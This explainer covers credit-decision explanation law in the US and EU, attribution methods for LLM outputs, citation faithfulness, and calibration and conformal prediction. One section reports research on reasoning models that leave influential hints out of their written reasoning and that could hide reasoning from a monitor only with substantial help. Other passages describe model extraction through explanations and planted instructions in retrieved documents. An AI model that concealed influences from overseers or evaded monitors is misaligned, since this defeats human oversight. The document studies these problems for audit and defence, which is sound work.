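The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* sets the detailed rules, which cover business as well as personal credit. The lender must give the specific, principal reasons. It can't just cite its internal standards or a score that was too low, according to the rule's text on BankersOnline, a compliance site. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant would find it odd.

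The rules don't require much detail, however. Under the regulation's Appendix C, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in August 2026, a notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender can also comply without giving any numbers or telling the applicant how far they were from approval.

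The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires lenders that use a credit bureau's score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. This disclosure does not satisfy ECOA (Federal Reserve, 2011), because the factors explain only the bureau's score, and the lender's own model may have led to the refusal for a different reason. ECOA applies only to creditors, but the FCRA's notice requirements also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report (CFPB circular, Federal Register, 2024). If an insurer refuses a burst-pipe claim because of an exclusion clause, state insurance rules apply instead of either law.

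The CFPB once had guidance specifically on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). As the law firm Krieg DeVault restates it, the CFPB's position was that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by arguing that its technology is too opaque to understand. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not tick items on the sample checklist that did not accurately describe their reasons.

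The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, acting director Russell Vought described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" but said the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The underlying duties have hardly changed. Regulation B has no exemption for complicated models, and under Appendix C, ticking the closest item on the form is not enough if the lender used a different factor. The Bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three areas of change, none of which concerns refusal notices: the end of liability for practices that are neutral on paper but have discriminatory effects, a narrower ban on discouraging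 applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. Lenders may now face less pressure from the federal regulator, but applicants can still sue under ECOA.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice read the restriction broadly enough to cover automated credit scoring, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A company that produces scores for clients may therefore be making decisions itself. For the insurance assistant, much would depend on whether the claims handler really decides or just approves the model's drafts.

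Lawyers argued for years over whether Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. The Court settled this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It also supplied a score that suggested very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

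An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over about a year, so that the customer could check all this.

The Court of Justice chose a different standard, holding in its judgment (available on the legal database BAILII) that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even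 if it is complex. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had disclosed.

For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether it would suffice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) likewise says only that this approach "could" be appropriate. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that providing counterfactuals will be enough to comply.

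Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision, it also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it could help someone turned down by a loan officer who relied on a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

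Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody can use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the article unchanged but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until systems are classified as high-risk, the right has no practical effect, as the European Commission explained in slides on the proposed change, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Systems that assess people's creditworthiness will count as high-risk, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). But the amended Act generally covers systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private lender that doesn't change its model may stay outside Article 86 for years. The insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing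 for life and health insurance, which do not include home insurance claims.

### What a list of attributions satisfies

Suppose the lender sends the applicant the raw list: missed payments +0.25, debt ratio +0.35, credit history +0.30, recent applications +0.10, income −0.10.

| Duty | What the list contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | A ranking from which to choose the principal reasons | Accurate wording, and any reasons from rules outside the model |
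| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Which data counted and in which direction | A plain account of how the lender used the data, including the threshold |
| AI Act Article 86, once it has effect | Some of the main elements of the decision | The system's role in the procedure, including what any human reviewer did |

A counterfactual can leave out a principal reason for the decision. "You would have been approved with a debt ratio of 40%" is useful advice, but it doesn't tell the scorecard applicant about the three missed payments, which added more points than anything else and would count as a principal reason under Regulation B. A list of attributions can't reliably show how much a change in the data would have altered the result, for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues proved. A lender that operates in both the US and Europe will probably need both kinds of explanation.

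### What explanations can give away

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more because it considered its method a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that an Austrian law excluding access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. An explanation that leaves out the formula will often avoid the conflict.

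Lenders also worry about gaming, where people change what the model measures without becoming more likely to repay. The risk depends on the feature. An applicant who learns that recent credit applications count can simply space them out, but reducing debt requires paying some of it off, which the lender may well welcome. Unverified, self-reported features are the easiest to game, and checking them is often a better defence than keeping them secret.

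Exact attributions can reveal the model. Someone who could submit test applications to the section 4 scorecard and see the attributions would notice that lowering the debt ratio from 45% to 40% reduces its attribution by 0.4, which is the difference between two entries on the card. A few dozen such tests would recover all the points. If the service returned only "approved" or "declined", the same person would have to search for the inputs where the decision changes. In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that an outsider can reconstruct a model from far fewer queries with gradient-based explanations than with predictions alone. For a purely linear model, one gradient reveals every weight. Counterfactuals also reveal information about the model, because each one lies just across the boundary between refusal and approval. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues found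 in 2020 that an attacker could use them to train close copies of a model with relatively few queries.

Explanations can also expose people in the training data. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick tested in 2021 whether an attacker could tell from an explanation that a particular person's record had been used for training. Gradient-based attributions leaked a significant amount of this information on some datasets. Attributions from methods that perturb the input leaked less. An explanation that consists of similar past customers' records discloses them without any attack.

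These experiments generally gave the attacker many queries and precise numerical answers. A refused applicant who receives one letter with four reasons and no figures learns very little about the model or other people. The danger is greater when a lender offers an online tool that explains any set of inputs. The lender can limit the number of queries, require each one to correspond to a real application, and round or omit the numbers. An auditor needs the exact attributions to check whether the reasons are faithful, so the lender should keep them and give the auditor separate access.

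## What a language model's answer was based on

The loan model has a handful of numerical inputs, but the insurance assistant might take in several thousand words of policy wording, handbook pages and claim history, and its output is a paragraph of text. An attribution method could give every token a number, but a claims handler could do little with the result. Deleting "not" reverses a clause, while deleting "pipe" may change nothing because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. *TracLLM* (2025) reports that methods such as Shapley values perform poorly on long inputs, require too much computation, or both.

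Researchers therefore now use sentences, retrieved passages, earlier messages or tool results as the inputs to the calculation. The output is now the probability that the model assigns to the answer it has already given, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. To explain a single statement, they multiply only the probabilities of that statement's tokens. If the model used a passage, the answer should become less probable when the passage is removed.

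### Attribution by removal

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built a method on this idea that later work uses as a standard comparison. It works as follows:

1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences, and keep the model's answer fixed.
2. Remove a random subset of the sources, giving each an even chance of staying.
3. Run the model on what is left and record the probability of the original answer, converted to log-odds.
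4. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present, with a penalty that sets small weights to zero.
6. Rank the sources by weight.

This is close to LIME, with passages in place of features. For example, suppose the assistant writes that the policy excludes the burst-pipe damage. It had three passages: last year's policy wording (W), a handbook page that quotes the same outdated exclusion (H), and the customer's claim history (C). The probability of the original statement might vary like this:

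| Passages present | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| W, H, C | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| W, H | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| W, C | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| H, C | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| W | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| H | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.06 | −2.75 |
| none | 0.05 | −2.94 |

The program looks for a starting value $b$ and weights $w_j$ that solve

$$\min_{b,w}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i-b-\sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

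where $y_i$ is the log-odds in run $i$, $v_{ij}$ is 1 if passage $j$ was present and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When the runs cover every subset once, a passage's weight without the penalty is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. This gives 3.27 for the old wording, 2.52 for the handbook page and 0.08 for the claim history. A penalty of $\lambda=0.05$ moves each weight 0.2 closer to zero, so the final weights are 3.07, 2.32 and 0.

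The example takes seven extra model calls, assuming the service saved the token probabilities from the original run. Each call takes less time than writing a new answer, because the model can score a finished text in one pass.

Removing one passage at a time would take only three calls, but the result would be misleading. The probability falls only to 0.82 without the old wording and to 0.90 without the handbook page, because either passage alone can support the answer. Without both, it falls to 0.06. Testing random subsets reveals this overlap, although a linear model can't represent it exactly. The fitted model predicts a probability of about 0.64 when only the old wording is missing, compared with the actual 0.82.

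Trying every subset is impossible for longer texts. In one of the researchers' examples, the source for an answer about the weather in Antarctica had 98 sentences. Removing them one at a time would have taken 98 runs, but ContextCite used 32. So few runs are enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat one-at-a-time removal, gradients and text similarity. It also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, which could help an insurer whose assistant reads documents from claimants.

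If the model answers from what it learned in training, no passage should get much weight. However, a passage can also get a low weight because it repeats something the model learned in training. A low weight therefore means that the model could have given the same answer without the passage, though it may still have used the passage.

### Faster methods and longer histories

Thirty-two extra passes per answer are practical for a disputed claim but take a lot of compute if run for every response. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute by running the removals on a smaller model in place of the real one. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) chooses each new subset based on the results so far rather than at random, and reports up to 30% fewer model calls.

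Using attention weights saves much more computation. These weights determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one, and the model computes them anyway, in hundreds of separate units called attention heads. Averaging over the heads gives good attributions for some models and bad ones for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that instead learns how much weight to give each head. AT2 removes random parts of the input 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples and finds the combination of heads that best predicts the effects. After that, it needs no removals. Its attributions were about as good as those from many removals per answer, and each took less than half the time of a single forward pass.

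Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes, as many as explaining 2,000 answers with 32 removals each, so a heavily used assistant would soon save as many passes as the training took. But AT2 needs access to the model's internal values, which companies that rent a model through a provider's interface usually don't have.

Agents add a further difficulty because their input includes the results of their own earlier actions. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, so that a program can score each one. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat each action as having one primary cause, sometimes with a chain of further steps. They labelled more than 1,300 agent runs this way to test attribution methods.

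Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, object that one action can be based on several things. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the company's policy may explain why it was allowed to cancel, while the customer's first message explains which booking number it used. Their method therefore takes the auditor's question as an input. Small open models read the log and compare the actual action with an alternative that lacks the part being asked about, such as a cancellation without that booking number. Gradients show which parts of the log affect the choice between the two, and the method gives extra weight to words related to the question.

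Each small model needs two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 64 forward passes for ContextCite in the same test. The full system combines three small models and uses a larger one when their answers differ. It found the correct source for 64.5% of the questions, while the best frontier model found it for 60.4% when given the whole log. An auditor can use a system that is wrong about a third of the time to decide where to look first, but its output is not evidence of what happened. Because the small models did not take the action, Liu and colleagues define their result as the basis visible in the log, not as a cause inside the model that acted.

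### Correct and faithful citations

The easiest way to get sources is to tell the model to cite them as it writes. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the statement. Suppose the assistant learned in training that home insurance usually covers burst pipes, writes this in its draft, and then cites a clause that happens to support it. That citation is correct but unfaithful. If the assistant misreads an exclusion for slow leaks and cites it as a reason to refuse the claim, the citation is faithful but incorrect. The claims handler mainly needs correct citations, because they make the draft quick to check, while the engineer who wants to know why the draft is wrong needs faithful ones.

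Most work on citations measures only whether they are correct. For example, *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to link each citation marker to the content of its document. This improved citation quality by 5.8% on average over the best earlier method, but the benchmark measured whether the cited documents supported the answer, not whether the model used them. *MegaMem* (2026) checks which documents support an answer after the model writes it. This cut the average number of listed documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing answer quality. The shorter list gives a handler less to read but doesn't show which documents shaped the answer.

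Whether a citation is faithful depends on what happens inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They asked it simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more or less likely to begin a citation after its answer.

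The decision to cite depended on many components throughout the model. In an important early step, the model matched names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model's internal representation of the word in the question changed in a way that later promoted a citation. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a citation may come from a shortcut that runs alongside the production of the answer. They also restored over 90% of missing citations by strengthening the relevant components by 20%, and removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones by weakening others by 40%.

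That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The irrelevant documents were random sentences about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that did not mention its capital would have been a harder test. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not establish that answering and citing are separate processes. The evidence comes from a single small model, and on questions that required several documents, strengthening the same components only raised the share of fully correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%.

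A model may find the right answer in a set of documents but cite too few of them. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) isolated this problem by scoring citations only where the answer was correct. The study gave 18 models questions that each came with about 20 documents. When one document contained the answer, nearly all the models except the smallest cited it over 95% of the time. When the answer required a chain of two to four documents, Llama-3.3-70B cited 49% of the necessary documents and GPT-5.2, the best model tested, cited 87%.

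The missing documents were mostly from early in the chain. An insurance assistant with this weakness might cite the clause that limits a payment but not the schedule that shows the clause applies to this house. Combining the model's own citations with attention weights and a conventional search raised the average score of each of the six models tested by at least 5%.

The size of the cited passage matters too. Many systems have the model cite single sentences because people can check them quickly. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on the same documents, divided into pieces of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. A second language model judged whether the cited pieces were relevant and whether together they supported each statement. The researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text,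 to avoid rewarding models for citing more.

Scores were usually highest with pieces of four to eight sentences. Among statements by Llama-3.3-70B that cited 8 to 15 sentences, the score was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with pieces of eight. One likely reason is that a sentence often depends on its neighbours, for example when "he" refers to someone named two sentences earlier. Across the four models, switching to the best piece size changed answer correctness by −2.3% to +4.4%.

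These figures probably overstate the advantage of long passages. A piece counts as relevant if any part of it is, which is more likely for eight sentences than for one. The uncertainty ranges for 0.37 and 0.67 also overlap. Still, an insurer could reasonably have its assistant cite whole clauses and then use attribution by removal to highlight the sentence that mattered most.

### Training a model to name what it relied on

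Suppose a claims handler writes "I think this is excluded" and the assistant agrees. The handler would like to know whether the assistant would have given the same answer without the suggestion. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell the user this. They asked factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the model to finish with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on. Then they asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When the model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer in at most one of the four reruns, and as not influential if it did so in at least three.

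Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it named an influential suggestion and how often it correctly left out one that was not influential. Guessing gives 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 10%, named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of those that had made no difference, so its score was $(0.71+0.35)/2=0.53$.

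The researchers then trained four smaller open models on their own answers, changing only the final line so that it matched the result of the reruns. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on randomly shuffled lines produced no improvement, so the models had learned more than the format.

These scores make the task look easier than it is. A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. On the harder cases, where the answer and the suggestion agree, the simple rule is no better than chance, while the three main trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82.

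The skill also transferred only partly to other kinds of information. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting its reliance on tool results, a drop from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information fixed this and helped with some new kinds, but it hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model. An insurer's assistant depends heavily on such instructions, so a final line reading "none" could be falsely reassuring. Zhou and colleagues recommend also checking high-stakes systems by rerunning the model without each piece of information in turn.

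### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is, researchers introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the text mentions it.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

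In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with models trained specifically to reason, which the earlier models were not. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

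More recent experiments compare the reasoning with the final answer. Richard Young's 2026 studies of reasoning models, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that models mention misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Zhou's team found an extreme case after training a model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned 80% of them, but the final answers mentioned none. The reasoning also mentioned 32% of the suggestions that had made no difference. When the team instead trained the same model to name its sources in the final line, that line contradicted the draft in the reasoning in 26% of the responses that had one. An auditor who reads the reasoning and a customer who reads the answer could therefore get different accounts of the same decision.

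Some researchers reply that the hint experiments test reasoning that the model doesn't need. A model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, so it doesn't have to mention the suggestion in its reasoning. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished this from tasks that a model can do only by writing down intermediate steps. On such tasks, the models they tested could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions. Also in 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested hints that took some calculation to use and found that the models' reasoning almost always showed the calculation.

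Chen's team found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This is compatible with the reply, because a harder question doesn't make the hint any harder to use. Written reasoning is more likely to reveal an influence that has to pass through the text. If the insurance assistant calculates a payment from the age of a carpet, a depreciation table and an excess, its written steps are probably informative, and someone can check the arithmetic. If the tone of the customer's message made the assistant more suspicious, that influence needs no written step, so its absence from the reasoning is little evidence that the tone had no effect.

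Attribution by removal can also test the reasoning text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry applied AT2 to a small reasoning model, treating sentences of its reasoning as possible sources of the final answer. A sentence with a high score affected the answer, whatever its content. This kind of test needs the complete reasoning text, which many companies can't get.

### What providers let a company see

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can store all of the model's reasoning, but a company that rents a model depends on what the provider returns. In 2025, DeepSeek's interface returned the full text, while OpenAI's and Google's returned only summaries, and only on request. Anthropic returned the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. OpenAI and Anthropic could also supply the reasoning in encrypted form, which customers could send back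 with the next request but not read. Providers can change these rules with each new model, so an insurer should check them for the exact version it uses, and again before upgrading.

A summary is enough to show a handler roughly how the assistant approached a claim. It is much weaker for an audit, because it may leave out the one sentence that mentioned an improper influence, and the insurer can't tell whether it has. The insurer should therefore record in the log whether it holds the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, so that nobody later mistakes a summary for the original.

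ContextCite needs the probability of a particular finished answer, which an interface that only generates new text may not provide. Rerunning the assistant without one of the documents and comparing the answers works with any interface, provided the insurer has kept the exact prompt and documents. With five documents and four reruns for each, as in Zhou's test, this takes 20 extra calls. That would be a lot for every claim but a small expense when a customer disputes a refusal.

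## Calibrated confidence scores and when to hand a case to a person

Checks like these are too slow to run on every claim, so a company needs a way to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. It could use the scores from a conventional classifier, which rates each possible answer between 0 and 1, but those scores may be far from the true probabilities because training rewards the model for separating cases from one another.

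Suppose few past borrowers defaulted, so the lender's engineers count each defaulter four times in training to give defaults more influence on the model. The model's odds of default will then be about four times too high. An applicant with a true default risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, gets odds of 4 to 9, which is 31%. The model may still rank applicants well, but the service will refuse this one because 31% is above its 20% threshold. Neural networks have a similar problem for other reasons. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer designs and training methods made networks more accurate but their probabilities less reliable.

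### Measuring calibration

A confidence score $q$ is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=q)=q$$

for every value of $q$, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Suppose an insurer's classifier sorts 100 claims by cause of damage, and claims handlers then establish the true causes:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
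| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. For the 100 claims the score is 0.194, and lower is better.

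Calibration error alone can be misleading. If the insurer gave every claim a confidence of 0.74, the overall accuracy, the calibration error would be zero, but the score would no longer help anyone choose which claims to check. Changing 0.9 to 0.80 and 0.6 to 0.65 also brings the calibration error to zero, but keeps the two groups apart. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.192 for the constant and 0.187 for the two corrected values. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on one measure of calibration, and the best was a dummy model that gave every case the same probability.

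### Errors that bins and averages hide

Real scores take many values, so engineers usually group them into bins before comparing confidence with accuracy. Wide bins can hide miscalibration. If a single bin held all 100 claims, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.74, so the calibration error would be 0.04 instead of 0.08. The underconfidence at 0.6 would partly cancel the overconfidence at 0.9. Very narrow bins can overstate the error, because each contains so few cases that chance variation looks like miscalibration.

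A confidence score can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups of people. Suppose the 60 claims at 0.9 came from 30 flats, where the classifier was right 27 times, and 30 houses, where it was right 21 times. Lowering the score to 0.8 makes it correct on average, but ten points too low for flats and ten points too high for houses. An engineer can find this only by measuring accuracy separately for each group, which takes many labelled cases. With only 30 houses, the measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

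### Correcting the scores after the model

A calibrator is a small component that corrects the model's score before the service applies its threshold. Engineers fit it on cases that have known outcomes and were not in the model's training data, because models tend to be overconfident about their training cases. In the table, $z$ is the score in log-odds and $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability.

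| Calibrator | Correction | Data it needs | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/T)$ | Least, since it fits one number | The order of cases, and which answer is most likely |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az+b)$ | A little more, for two numbers | The order of cases if $a$ is positive, though a case can cross 50% |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase of any shape | Most, since it fits the height of every step | The order of cases, except that cases on the same step become ties |

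For the 100 claims, the best temperature is about 1.5. It changes 0.9 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.80, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.57, further from the observed 0.65. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, so it can't lower one score and raise another on the same side of 0.5. Platt scaling can match both groups, with $a=0.43$ and $b=0.45$, and so can isotonic regression. But a perfect match on the cases used for fitting is no evidence that the correction will work on new ones.

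The same limitation matters for the lender that counted each defaulter four times. This weighting added about 1.39 to every log-odds score. Platt scaling can subtract that shift, but temperature scaling can't because it only divides scores. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested calibrators on models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with this kind of weighting, and isotonic regression was best for four of the five models.

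Larger comparisons are less favourable to isotonic regression. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data and ranked calibrators by how much they improved the Brier score. A calibrator can't make a model better at telling cases apart, so any improvement comes from better calibration. Smooth corrections beat isotonic regression and binning, which often reduced the measured calibration error while making the predictions worse overall. For yes-or-no questions, Platt scaling was among the three best methods when applied to log-odds, but it made some models worse when applied directly to probabilities, as the popular scikit-learn library does.

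Some models are better left uncalibrated. In the *CalArena* tests, no calibrator consistently improved on the original scores across the older kinds of tabular model, including random forests and XGBoost. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling reduced log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, in only about half of their comparisons, and that the strongest models seldom benefited from any calibrator. Part of the harm may come from setting aside cases for calibration, which leaves fewer for training. A lender should therefore compare two or three calibrators with the uncalibrated scores, using the Brier score on recent cases not used to fit any of them.

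Engineers have to refit the calibrator whenever they retrain the model, because the new version will make different errors. They also have to refit it when outcomes change. If a recession doubles everyone's odds of default, an applicant with a predicted risk of 25% has a true risk of 40%. Platt scaling can correct this with a new value of $b$, which engineers can estimate from a modest number of recent outcomes. Temperature scaling can't correct it, because it always leaves 50% at 50%. Isotonic regression can, but *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that its results vary more when the calibration set is small, as it will be just after a change.

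### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting a score, conformal prediction uses it to build a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For an insurer that wants the set to contain the true cause of damage 90% of the time, it works as follows:

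1. Set aside some claims with known causes that the model did not see in training, for example 99.
2. Give each a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause.
3. Sort the scores and take number $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $n$ is the number of claims and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. With 99 claims and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it equals 0.70.
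4. For a new claim, include every cause whose nonconformity score would be at most 0.70, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a new claim 0.55 for a burst pipe, 0.35 for a slow leak and 0.10 for a storm, the set contains the burst pipe and the slow leak, because both reach 0.30. If it gives 0.92 for a burst pipe, the set contains only that. If no cause reaches 0.30, the set is empty, which is a good reason to ask a person.

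The method works because the nonconformity score of the new claim's true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99 scores. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being no higher than the cut-off. The same procedure works for numerical predictions. If the 90th smallest error among 99 repair estimates is $800, the interval for a new repair is the estimate plus or minus $800.

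The formal guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{the set contains the true answer})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit assumes no tied scores. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. The model doesn't have to be any good, but a bad one will produce sets too large to be useful.

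The probability is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases, so the long-run coverage of any one cut-off (the share of sets that contain the truth) can differ from 90%. The difference is typically about three percentage points with 99 calibration cases and one point with 999.

The coverage guarantee is an average over easy and hard cases. If 900 easy claims have 95% coverage and 100 hard ones have 45%, overall coverage is 90%. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets that contain a single answer. At 90% coverage, 100 errors are allowed in 1,000 claims. If 600 of those claims get single-answer sets and all 100 errors fall among them, only 83% of those single answers are right. An insurer that plans to automate claims with single-answer sets has to measure their accuracy directly.

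### Coverage for groups and under drift

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual without further assumptions, so researchers aim for coverage within groups. They can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but small groups have too few calibration cases. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*. If a group has too few cases to contain the required score and engineers use its largest score instead, coverage is only $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases in the group. Four cases give 80% coverage whatever the target, and a 95% target needs at least 19 cases.

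A single cut-off for everyone fails in a different way. If a group's forecasts have large errors more often, the common interval will be too narrow for that group, and collecting more data won't help. In the forecasts, a separate cut-off gave 58% coverage against a target of 95% for patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, and the common cut-off gave 83% against a target of 90% for those with the most severe symptoms. At least one of the two approaches fell short for the highest-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of patient characteristic, dataset, model and target. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 to the common cut-off, but its detailed results don't support this. In one dataset, that approach reached or nearly reached the 95% target for eight of nine high-risk groups.

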